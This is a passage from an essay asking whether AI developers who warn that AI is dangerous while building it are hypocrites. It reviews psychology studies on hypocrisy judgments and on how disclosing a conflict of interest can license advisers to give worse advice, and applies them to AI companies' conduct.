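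In six studies with 3,545 people, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (*On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, 2023) found that speakers who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and acted on that view, met more disapproval than hypocrites who preached strict honesty and lied. This may not contradict Jordan's results, because her honest hypocrites still called the behaviour wrong, while Huppert's speakers defended it. A developer that says "this is dangerous, and building it is the right thing to do" sounds more like Huppert's speakers, so it could receive less credit for honesty than its executives expect.

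Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge competent hypocrites more harshly than incompetent ones, because they think the inconsistency is deliberate. People would probably also judge a company's hypocrisy more harshly if its leaders have a reputation for brilliance.

These studies don't settle who deserves blame. Participants answered questions about infidelity, missed deadlines and music, and a developer that calls AI dangerous stops short of calling its own work wrong. But the results suggest that people resent hypocrites mainly for misleading them, which is also a good reason to blame a hypocrite. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, a philosophy paper, similarly argues that we object to hypocrisy to keep moral statements reliable as signals. By that standard, a developer that describes its own conduct accurately has a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy.

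A doctor who smokes is still right that smoking kills. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people often accuse a speaker of hypocrisy because they want to reject a message that threatens them. Someone who owns shares in chip companies, or a legislator who would rather not regulate AI, may find it convenient to discuss Amodei's character instead of his evidence.

### Does disclosure make people less careful?

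Another worry is that someone who has warned you might feel freer to take risks at your expense. Psychologists call this *moral licensing*, and the best-known evidence that disclosure can cause it comes from an experiment with jars of coins.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). As Cain describes the experiment in his dissertation, 147 Carnegie Mellon students played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own guess, and they earned more the closer it was to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, and some of their estimators saw a note in large bold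 type telling them so.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted accurate guesses suggested $16.48. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators did discount the advice when they read the disclosure, but by much less than the advisers had raised it. Their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew their incentives, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount what they said. Moore favoured the guilt explanation in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, saying participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more". The experiment measured what advisers wrote, so it can't fully separate the two explanations. The same team found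 similar effects on what advisers and estimators earned in a larger experiment in which 261 people estimated house prices.

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) replicated the result with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh, who estimated how many dots in a grid were filled in. Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by an average of 29 dots when the conflict was hidden and 92 when they had to disclose it.

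They then let a new group of advisers refuse the conflict of interest. When the choice would stay secret, 63% of advisers accepted the incentive to mislead. When they would have to disclose it, only 33% did, and the advice was better on average. Among those who accepted, disclosure no longer led to significantly more exaggeration. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to feel licensed by a situation they have chosen. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret, 16% if they had to disclose it, and 23% if they could choose whether to disclose it.

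Disclosure sometimes improves advice even without that choice, according to studies cited in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020). In the paper's own six experiments, with 1,766 people, clients trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict, even if the advice was good. But disclosure could increase trust when it showed that the adviser had recommended something against her own interest. A developer might gain trust in the same way by supporting a rule that would clearly cost it money.

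Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for several kinds of medicine, both branded and generic, after a Massachusetts law on disclosing drug companies' payments to them. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

An AI warning differs from a conflict-of-interest disclosure in that the advisers admitted to a motive for misleading people, whereas a developer admits that its product is dangerous. How students behave with a few dollars at stake is also weak evidence of how a company would behave with billions at stake. But the experiments do give a reason to check what a developer spends on precautions, rather than assume that talking about danger makes it more careful.

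They also suggest when to be most suspicious. Licensing appeared when advisers could not avoid the conflict, but not when they had chosen it. AI developers chose to enter the field, but many now say that competition forces them to continue. An executive who believes this and has warned everyone is in much the same position as the advisers with the jars of coins.
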